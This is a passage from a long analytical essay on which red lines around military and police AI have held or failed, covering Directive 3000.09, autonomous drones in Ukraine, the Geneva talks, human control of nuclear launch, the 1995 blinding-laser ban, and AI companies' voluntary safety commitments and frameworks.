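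The shortage of people who check targets predates the war. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades when the military focused on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

The cuts are a case of non-enforcement, since the Pentagon still says it protects civilians but employs fewer people to make sure that it does. Bryant told ProPublica that there was "zero accountability". Meanwhile, spending on the software has risen. On 9 March, nine days after the strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a permanent programme with its own budget line, and the Pentagon has asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system in 2027.

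## Autonomous weapons, nuclear launch and blinding lasers

Officers order the strikes on targets that Maven recommends. Autonomous weapons, which need no such order, come under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Governments have discussed international rules for these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on any. But the United States, Britain, France and China have all said that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind, before any army had used them widely.

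### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 does not ban any weapon. It also does not require a "human in the loop" (a person who approves each attack), though many people believe it does. Before the directive's last revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase had never appeared in the department's policy.

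If an officer sends out a drone to destroy any tank of a certain model that it finds within a ten-kilometre square over the next hour, the drone is an autonomous weapon under the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A model of tank is too general to count as a "specific target group", so the drone is choosing its own targets. The Pentagon can still build and use such a weapon if three senior officials approve it twice.

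Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. They have to verify that commanders will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", that the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask an operator for more instructions.

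At the review before the weapon goes into service, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research, and the military must show demonstrated results rather than plans. Realistic tests must include an enemy trying to fool the weapon. Engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. If the military later substantially changes the algorithms, the mission or the kind of target, the reviews start again.

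Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review. One exemption covers defensive systems that an operator supervises and that shoot at objects, such as the Phalanx gun, which fires automatically at missiles approaching a warship too fast for a sailor to aim at each one. A similar gun that selected people as targets would need the full review. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles, and it does not apply to the CIA, which has flown its own armed drones, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted.

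The directive is a procedure rather than a red line, because it lists no use that officials must refuse to approve. It is a fairly demanding procedure that requires the armed services to test a weapon, train its operators and take legal advice, and it identifies who is answerable for approving a bad one. In the US view, a commander exercises judgment by deciding to launch a weapon whose behaviour and limits are well understood. The weakness is that the commander's knowledge may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes, and this problem grows the longer the weapon searches for a target.

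Outsiders can't check how well the reviews work, or tell whether they have rejected dangerous designs or approved everything. In September 2023 a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Just Security wrote in July 2026 that it knew of no report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also of no Pentagon statement ruling it out.

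### The order to rewrite it

Trump's June 2026 memorandum set an early September deadline for updating the directive, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The White House also ordered annual reviews after that. The first version lasted a little over ten years, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy has never had a fixed revision cycle before.

Annual reviews could improve the directive. Its definitions apply to individual weapons, and CSIS argues that the whole chain from finding a target to striking it should now be treated as a weapon system. But the memorandum also tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the senior review is the most obvious barrier. A week after the order, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk.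 He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the danger if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment.

OpenAI's contract ties its limit on autonomous weapons to whatever department policy requires, so a looser directive would loosen that limit as well as the rules for the armed forces' own engineers.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill, finished five days after Trump's order, would make the rules harder to loosen. It would put the review process into law, require weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and set up a register of failures and near misses. The last two measures directly address the secrecy problem, at least for Congress. But the bill relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to enforce much of this, and Liang reports that the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House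 committee's version told the Pentagon to update the directive and left it most of the choices. In the summer of 2026, it was uncertain whether the Senate text would pass the full Congress.

### Jamming and self-guiding drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has pushed weapons towards autonomy more than any policy document has. Pilots steer small attack drones using video sent back by radio. Both armies jam these signals, and they tend to place the most jammers around the vehicles and positions that pilots most want to hit. Hills or trees can also block the signal as a drone dives. So the connection often fails in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot needs it most.

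Engineers responded with terminal guidance. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the video still works, and software on the drone then tracks that patch of the picture from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the video cuts out. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher on Ukraine's military technology, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If she is right, an army with the software needs about a quarter as many drones for the same number of hits, so neither side seems likely to give it up.

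Terminal guidance does not by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon explicitly includes weapons with terminal guidance, as long as an operator has selected the target. Homing missiles have worked on the same principle for decades. According to Just Security, early versions of the American Switchblade 600 drone could also pursue a selected target after losing contact, although operators flew them until the final dive.

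The difficulty starts when the drone loses sight of the vehicle, perhaps because of smoke. If the software searches again and settles on a similar vehicle 50 metres away, a machine has picked that target, though nobody meant it to. It is another small step to let the drone search a stretch of road after the signal fails and attack the first tank it recognises. The same camera and computer could do all of this, so an army could cross the line with a software update.

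Reports of drones choosing their own targets are fewer and less well supported than reports of terminal guidance. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields. The drones could correct their course after losing the radio signal and use computer vision to identify and rank targets. But according to Just Security, operators still selected the final target groups on their screens, so the attack was probably semi-autonomous.

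The strongest candidate for a fully autonomous weapon is the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that flies around looking for something to attack. It works where jamming rules out radio control, and it can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without an operator. Ukraine has access to the wreckage, which is good evidence of what the drone carries but weak evidence of how a particular drone came to hit its target. Ukraine also has an interest in making Russian weapons sound frightening.

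A similar argument over Libya was never settled. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that hunted supply convoys and retreating fighters there without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded the drones had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputed this and says a human operator carries out the Kargu-2's precision strikes.

Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, has a better claim to be the first. It detects enemy radar and destroys it without further instructions. The Harpy attracted little protest, probably because a radar transmitter is easy to identify and is nearly always military. Soldiers and civilians on foot are much harder to tell apart. Activists at the UN talks in November 2026 said that some armies had already used drones that can strike independently, but only in a few instances, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN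 talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### The UN talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and in 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026, and governments asked the experts to formulate "elements" of a possible instrument without deciding what kind it would be.

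By then most governments favoured a binding treaty or were open to one, 98 of them by the count of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations at the convention's review conference in November 2026. But the convention takes decisions by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal.

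The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only after that whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The change from "elements" to an instrument is real but small. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) complained that the military powers had imposed "many obstacles", but said a protocol was still possible.

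The main opponents of binding rules on autonomous weapons were the United States, Russia and Israel. The United States preferred voluntary norms. It voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2023 but against one in 2025. Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons, and that any rules must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

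China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it has defined them narrowly. Among other things, the weapon must be impossible to stop after launch, kill regardless of the target, and learn to do more than its makers expected. No army would want to buy such a weapon, so China could sign a ban on those terms and keep every drone it is likely to build.

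Supporters of a treaty reply to Russia that governments wrote the law of war for human decisions. The law requires an attacker to judge whether a person is surrendering, or whether the likely civilian deaths are excessive, and it is unclear who breaks the law when a machine gets this wrong. Russia's argument has some merit, because an officer who releases a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is already committing a crime. But a prosecutor would have to prove what the officer knew about the software, and a treaty could avoid this problem by specifying in advance which weapons no officer may release.

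Much of the disagreement is over whether to require "meaningful human control" or "appropriate" human judgment. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, and the International Committee of the Red Cross uses the same phrase. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", close to the American wording, and British military policy to "appropriate human oversight". "Control" implies that a person can affect what the weapon does, so a drone that nobody can contact might not meet that standard. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and the army using the weapon would normally be the first to assess whether its judgment was appropriate. Neither phrase has an agreed definition, though, and "meaningful" could be interpreted almost as loosely as "appropriate".

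Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, condemned a 14th year of talks "while these weapons enable atrocities". The pessimists have the better case on binding force, because the mandate does not remove the veto and the states that blocked negotiations in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

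The willing majority could negotiate its own treaty outside the convention, as other groups of states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The text would be stronger, but the countries building most of the weapons would not sign it.

### Who decides on a nuclear launch

Some governments have made a much clearer commitment on nuclear weapons, at least on paper. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a similar statement that July in a paper for the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The British government had separately promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its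 strategic systems.

China first made such a promise on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A month later Congress added to the annual defence act a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions".

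These commitments differ in how much they cover:

| Commitment | What it reserves for people | Form |
|---|---|---|
| US posture review and joint paper with Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons | Government policy |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint statement by two leaders |
| US defence act, December 2024 | Actions that carry out the president's decision | Statute, as a statement of policy |
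| Senate committee bill, June 2026 | Any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Proposed prohibition in statute |

The 2022 wording is the broadest because it covers both the information that reaches the president and the order the president gives. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, and it neither defines human control nor provides a way to verify it.

### Whether the nuclear commitment has weakened

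Neither the United States nor China is known to have given software the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The American commitment lost some of its written support when Trump rescinded the Biden guidance, which prohibited removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to nuclear decisions. The public text of the White House order does not mention nuclear weapons, but the order called for a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, either of which could contain the same prohibition. The December 2024 statute was unaffected.

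This was probably a side effect of deleting a predecessor's policy, since nobody in the administration has argued for automated launch. If Congress passes the senators' proposal, a president could no longer remove the rule with one sentence. A bipartisan group of lawmakers first sought a statutory ban in 2023, and according to Liang, the Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted one in June 2026.

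Russia had made no comparable promise when Biden and Xi met. It had also inherited Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, the closest thing to an automated launch system that any country is known to have built. The Soviet Union designed it in case an American strike killed its leaders. According to published accounts, once the leadership has switched it on in a crisis, the system checks for nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it finds both, it passes the authority to launch to a few officers in a protected bunker, which leaves the last step to people. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, reminded Trump about Dead Hand during an exchange of threats on social media.

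### Software that shapes the decision

Sceptics of these promises accept that a person will give the order, but worry about what that person will know. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and after satellites have detected it and officers have assessed the warning, a president might have less than ten minutes to choose a response. Nearly everything the president saw in that time would come from software that had detected the launch, estimated how many missiles there were and where they were heading, and set out the options.

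On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused it. Petrov distrusted the system partly because it was new and he knew its faults. An officer might find it harder to distrust software that has been right for years and produces confident explanations.

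Missile warnings can be unreliable for the same reason as police watchlist matches, which is that real cases are rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is one in 1,000 in any year and the warning system gives one false alarm every ten years. Over 1,000 years there would be about 100 false alarms and one real one, so 99 percent of alarms would be false. If better software cut false alarms to one a century, 10 of every 11 alarms would still be false. The improvement would be well worth having, but officers might trust the alarms more than it justifies.

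AI could also make nuclear decisions safer by catching false alarms. In 1979 someone loaded a training scenario into the live American warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced reports of a mass attack. Software that compares several kinds of sensor might have caught both errors within seconds, leaving a president more time. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, made roughly this argument in 2024, when he said that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions.

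Of the commitments in the table, only the 2022 policy addresses the sceptics' point, and it requires just a human "in the loop". An officer who reads out a machine's summary might satisfy that requirement. The Senate committee's bill does not cover planning. On 2 June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but Liang notes that the committee did not include it. Under the bill, a president could make a fully human decision between three options that software had drawn up.

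Governments can easily promise human control of the launch itself, because no leader wants to hand that power to a machine. The pressure to automate would come from the fear that an enemy could destroy a country's leaders before they could act. That fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, and shorter warning times would increase it.

### The 1995 ban on blinding lasers

The same convention that has failed to agree on autonomous weapons banned blinding lasers by consensus. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986, and the Red Cross held meetings on it with doctors, lawyers and military experts between 1989 and 1991. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Technicians could see that a portable laser aimed at a person's eyes would destroy the retina from far away and without warning.

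States adopted the protocol on blinding laser weapons in Vienna on 13 October 1995, and it took effect in July 1998. More than 100 have joined, including China, Russia and, since 2009, the United States. Its first article bans using laser weapons "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. It also bans transferring them to anyone.

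The phrase "one of their combat functions" stops a state from evading the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second purpose. Permanent blindness means an irreversible loss of vision to worse than 20/200 in both eyes, which any eye doctor can measure. The word "unenhanced" excludes soldiers looking through magnifying sights. Other articles require states to take feasible precautions against blinding people with ordinary lasers, and exempt accidental blinding when an army lawfully uses a laser against, for instance, an enemy's optical equipment.

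The ban does not forbid states from developing or keeping blinding lasers. It also leaves dazzlers legal, lasers that temporarily overwhelm a person's sight. American troops later used dazzlers to stop drivers at checkpoints in Iraq.

No army is confirmed to have used a laser designed to blind since the protocol took effect, but China has been accused of harming people with other lasers. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two of its pilots, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some members of a crew with a green laser, and China replied that it had used the light to measure distance. China disputed the facts in both cases but did not claim a right to blind people, and the injuries were not permanent. The rule meets all three conditions for a line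 that has held.

### Why the laser ban worked

The most common explanation is that blinding lasers had little military value. A blinding laser needs a clear line to its target, as a rifle does, and smoke, fog or goggles can stop it. An army that can see an enemy soldier can usually shoot him. Armies therefore lost little by giving up the weapon, particularly since the protocol still allowed every use of lasers they cared about.

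There is evidence that blinding lasers were not banned simply because militaries thought them useless. In 1995 the US Army was close to producing a rifle-mounted laser, officially to disable enemy optics. A Chinese state company was offering a portable laser, the ZM-87, at arms fairs, and its advertised purposes included injuring eyes at a range of two to three kilometres. The Pentagon changed its policy on 1 September 1995, six weeks before the vote on the ban, and cancelled the rifle laser soon afterwards.

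The timing probably helped. Few officers or manufacturers depended on these lasers yet, while the Chinese sales effort showed that almost anyone could soon get one. The United States had more to lose from that than most countries, because its advantage in the air depended on its pilots' eyesight. A ban protected American forces from a cheap weapon and required the United States to give up only a marginal one.

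Horror at the injury also mattered. The Red Cross argued that no military purpose could justify blinding someone for life, since an army needs to put a soldier out of action only for the duration of a battle. Governments could explain this argument to the public without technical detail. But horror did not prevent the spread of anti-personnel mines, which maim people just as visibly and which many armies valued. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty because they wanted the weapon for their defence, while no country has left the laser protocol.

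Together, the cases suggest that low military value was the most important reason and that the other factors made it possible to act on it. But few armies have been tempted to break the ban, so the norm remains largely untested.

In 2015 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that the laser ban was a poor precedent for autonomous weapons, and the war in Ukraine has strengthened her case. Terminal guidance multiplies the number of hits from cheap drones, and letting them find their own targets should bring the same advantage wherever jamming is heavy. A doctor could also identify a breach of the laser ban from a victim's injuries, but not a breach of a ban on autonomous weapons, because an autonomous drone causes the same wounds as one flown by a pilot.

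The closest equivalent to the laser ban would be a narrower ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Armies could still use software against tanks, missiles and radar, much as the laser protocol let them keep laser rangefinders. The Red Cross has recommended such a ban since 2021, and Stop Killer Robots objects to the Geneva mandate partly because it delays one. Armies would give up far more than they did under the laser ban, because small drones in Ukraine attack soldiers on foot every day. The software would also have to detect when a crew climbs out of a tank, because the crew would change from a legal target to an illegal one within seconds.

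## What the lasting lines had in common

The ban on blinding lasers has lasted mostly because armies gave up little by accepting it. Comparing twelve red lines shows how far this explanation also applies to police forces and AI companies. The twelve do not include Directive 3000.09, because it prohibits nothing. The Israeli and American rules on checking targets are included, although they are internal orders rather than public pledges, because they show what can happen to a safeguard in wartime.

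| Line | Legal form | Wording | Who can undo it | Who can see a breach | Cost of keeping it | Who else could do it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco: no police facial recognition | City law | Precise | City or state lawmakers | The public, through yearly police reports | Moderate | Neighbouring forces | Held, some displacement |
| New Orleans: no police facial recognition | City law | Precise, with a loophole | City or state lawmakers | Police, Project NOLA | High from 2022 | State analysts, Project NOLA | Narrowing, displacement |
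| Santa Cruz: no predictive policing | City law | Untested | City or state lawmakers | City officials | None | Federal agencies | Held |
| Microsoft: no facial recognition for US police | Company terms | Precise | Microsoft | Microsoft | Low | Specialist vendors | Held |
| EU: no live police scanning, with exceptions | EU law | Precise on crimes, vague on delay | Parliament and governments | Regulators, if someone tells them | Moderate | Intelligence agencies | Held, barely tested |
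| Google: no AI for weapons | Company principles | Vague | Google | Google's staff | Low, then high | Palantir and others | Repeal |
| OpenAI: no military use | Usage policy | Broad | OpenAI | OpenAI | High | Other AI companies | Repeal |
| Anthropic: no autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans | Usage policy and contract | Short, undefined terms | Anthropic | The Pentagon | Very high | Eight other suppliers | Held by Anthropic, displacement |
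| Israeli military: an analyst verifies each target | Internal order | Vague | The military | The military | High | No one | Reinterpretation, by officers' accounts |
| US military: staff check targets for civilians | Policy | Vague | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | High | No one | Non-enforcement |
| Nuclear powers: a person decides on launch | Policies, joint statements | Precise on launch, vague on advice | Each government | Almost no one | Low | Rival states | Held |
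| 1995 protocol: no blinding lasers | Treaty | Very precise | Each state, by leaving | Any eye doctor | Low | Rival states | Held |

The ratings for wording and cost are judgements. The cost ratings are less reliable, because once a police force has broken a rule to get a tool, it is easy to say that the force badly wanted it.

### Cost

Cost separates the lines that held from those that failed more clearly than any other column. All six lines with a low or moderate cost still stand. Of the six that became expensive, five failed. The sixth, Anthropic's, survives in the company's terms while the Pentagon buys from other suppliers.

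A red line that is easy to keep may also change very little. Neither Microsoft's halt nor Santa Cruz's ban ended any police use that existed at the time. A promise can also become harder to keep, as Google's did when its military business grew.

Anthropic is the obvious counterexample, since it has kept its limits at the risk of losing billions of dollars. Nuclear weapons are a more troubling counterexample, because generals wanted to use them. In the 1950s American leaders expected small nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons. Admiral Arthur Radford, the country's top military officer, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use "just as soon as people could lay their hands upon them". Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, asks why he was wrong.

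Tannenwald argues that a taboo against the first use of nuclear weapons developed partly against the wishes of the United States, which wanted to keep that option and opposed efforts to ban it. Anti-nuclear campaigners, states without nuclear weapons and the United Nations pushed the other way for years. A tentative taboo already existed by the time the stalemate with the Soviet Union began to matter in the 1960s. She argues that the taboo restrained the United States even where deterrence did not.

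Realists, who explain state behaviour by power and interest, would call this ordinary prudence. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment, found that the American public had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judged their use mainly by whether it would work. This counts against explanations that rely on public revulsion, although presidents decide on nuclear use and survey respondents don't. Prudence and taboo are hard to separate here, because using a nuclear weapon has seldom looked both useful and safe. The history still makes it likely that a line can form against the wishes of the strongest state after decades of campaigning, but none of the AI lines has had that long.

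### Binding law

Four of the lines that still stand are law, but so were the bans in New Orleans and Virginia, which lawmakers reversed within two years. Microsoft's terms and the nuclear commitments have held, though they rest mainly on company or government policy. The nuclear taboo that Tannenwald describes is not a legal ban either. In 1996 the World Court found the use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful, but could not say whether that covered a state fighting for its survival. States have instead added partial restrictions, such as nuclear-free zones and promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that lack them. In Tannenwald's view, each restriction makes using the weapons harder to defend.

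Law seems to matter more for how a line fails than for whether it fails. New Orleans had to debate its reversal in public, and its police got back less than the first bill would have given them. Google removed its pledge with a blog post, and OpenAI removed its ban without announcing it. By its officers' accounts, the Israeli military did not have to change the wording of its rules.

### Precise wording

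*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) reviews research suggesting that clear and specific norms work better than ambiguous ones. The laser protocol and Microsoft's clause fit that pattern, but OpenAI's old ban on "military and warfare" doesn't, since it was dropped even though it was very clear.

Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, suggest why precision can make a norm less durable. They study international norms whose challengers are stronger than their defenders. When the wider context is changing, a precise norm dies because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, whereas a vague norm in a stable context survives with a narrower meaning. Their six case studies concern states, so the idea may not apply to a city council, but New Orleans fits it well. The city's outright ban left little room for interpretation when murders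 rose, and the council replaced it. Google first interpreted its vague pledge narrowly, when managers decided that a cloud contract with Israel did not breach it, and then deleted it once competition and politics had changed.

In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue that researchers in this field declare norms dead too soon. They re-examine four supposed deaths, including those of the norms against torture and mercenaries, and find that states had modified or replaced the norms or no longer needed them. They argue that compliance rises and falls, and that a norm can recover because it belongs to a larger set of rules. This partly fits New Orleans, where rules still limit each search, but the absolute promise there has ended, even if a weaker norm about careful use remains.

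Whether a rule requires restraint or action may matter as much as how precise it is. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect more argument over how to apply norms that require action. A ban on blinding lasers requires restraint, but a rule to verify each target requires action, and people can disagree indefinitely about how much verification is enough. Such arguments can strengthen a norm if others take part, but in Gaza the military interpreted its own rule in private.

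This is a problem for the campaign to require "meaningful human control" over weapons, because that requirement is also a duty to act. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be a duty of restraint, but a software update could still turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one.

### Visible breaches

The nuclear commitments have held, although no outsider could check whether a government had automated part of its launch process. In other cases, breaches became public but had few consequences. San Francisco's police reported five forbidden searches, and the city imposed no penalty. The deaths at the Minab school became known around the world within days, but the Pentagon still hasn't published its findings.

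Detecting a breach helps only if someone has the authority and the will to respond. Microsoft had both when journalists revealed that an Israeli unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that formal institutions help states respond by specifying what counts as a violation and how to punish it. They cite the sanctions and inspections after the Gulf War, when states could act together against Iraq because rules on chemical and biological weapons already existed.

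Finnemore and Sikkink also cite work by Margaret Keck and Sikkink suggesting that norms spread best when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to effect is short. The chain is short when a landmine blows off someone's leg. It was much longer in the Minab strike, and everyone involved can blame someone else, so even a terrible and visible harm does not lead to an obvious rule.

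### Reciprocity between rivals

The United States accepted the laser ban partly because it protected American pilots. Most police lines lack this reciprocity, since a city gets nothing in return for giving up facial recognition. Microsoft's halt on facial recognition sales to police has lasted six years, even though specialist vendors kept selling. So a line can last without reciprocity, at least where holding it requires little sacrifice.

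Some international norms have also spread without the support of every major power. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a new norm rarely takes off before about a third of states adopt it. By May 1997 some 60 states, roughly that share, supported a ban on anti-personnel mines, and by the end of the year 124 had signed the treaty, without the United States. The lack of reciprocity later weakened the treaty. Russia never joined, and the countries that decided to leave in 2025 are its neighbours.

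By 2023, about half the members of the UN, well above a third, favoured a binding treaty on autonomous weapons or were open to one, but no treaty has followed. Being open to a treaty is a much weaker commitment than adopting one, which may be part of the reason. Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states are "critical" because a norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Two such states, France and Britain, came to support a ban on landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and Israel have not come to support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

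### Shocks such as crime waves and wars

A crime wave or a war leads people to reconsider a rule, and local politics determines the outcome. New Orleans reversed its ban after a surge in murders, and the loosest target checks reported in Gaza came in the first weeks of a war. Killings rose across much of the United States in the same years, but the bans in San Francisco and Austin survived. Shocks also create red lines. Many of the city bans and all three of the big technology companies' halts followed George Floyd's murder, and Finnemore and Sikkink note that wars and depressions often send governments looking for new norms.

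### Reasons that run out

Some red lines depend on a fact about technology that later changes. Rosert and Sauer make this point about the campaign against autonomous weapons in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*. If the case for a ban is that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, the weapons become acceptable once they can. Axon's moratorium on facial recognition ended in much this way, and Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons could too. Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first in the case for a ban. The objection to blinding lasers is that they blind people, so improving the lasers would not answer it.

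Companies can still abandon red lines based on principle. Google's promise not to help with surveillance that violates international norms had nothing to do with accuracy, and the company deleted it on the same day as the weapons clause. Dignity is also harder to define than accuracy. A general could argue that a machine that kills fewer civilians shows them more respect than a frightened soldier does, and campaigners would need an answer that doesn't depend on error rates.

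### How much weight the comparison can bear

Twelve lines are far too few to separate six or seven explanations. Most of the AI lines are less than eight years old, whereas the laser protocol has lasted 31 years. The explanations also overlap. Nobody with power badly wanted blinding lasers, so states gave up little by banning them, and diplomats could agree on a precise text with little opposition. If a small sacrifice, precise wording and weak opposition occur together, we cannot tell from the table which of them made a line last.

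News coverage also distorts the sample, because it seldom reports on police forces that quietly obey a ban or quietly break one. Most of the known breaches came to light because someone leaked, sued or asked for records. Failures could therefore be over-represented or under-represented, and it is difficult to say which.

Scholars disagree on how to measure a norm's strength. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) describes measures based on legal status, compliance and how widely others accept the norm, and notes that assessments have often reached competing conclusions. Anthropic's limits, for example, held if judged by the company's own conduct but not if judged by what the Pentagon can do with AI.

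### The White House commitments of 2023

AI companies' safety promises offer a separate test, because they were made under different pressures from those in policing or war. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

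Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

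The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies averaged 17 percent on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but that cannot be right if 11 companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.

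The pattern fits the cost explanation. Every company reported what its models could do, which also advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute examine their models. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. The highest average, 92 percent, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but companies that made no models of this kind passed automatically. Among the eight companies that made them, the average was 84 percent.

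A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and some have good reasons to keep security measures secret. The scores also don't measure whether a company changed anything because of its promise. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, since the White House set up no way to monitor them. Much of the wording was also too vague to test. Companies agreed, for example, to "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", and Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step.

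### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies that had already published one and 13 more that had promised to do so before a summit in Paris in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted only 12 companies that had published one by December 2025. If both counts are right, at least five of the 17 had still not published a framework ten months after the deadline.

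Stelling and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The scores cover what companies wrote rather than what they did. The standards are harsh for a young field, but a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

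The main concern is the wording. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and they often left unclear who would make the final decision. No company scored above 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Without a log of changes, outsiders struggle to tell a sensible update from a retreat.

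Several frameworks also measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have released. This allows each company to loosen its rules because others have, so standards across the industry can fall without any company breaking its commitments. Reciprocity has the opposite effect under the laser ban, where each state holds back because others do.

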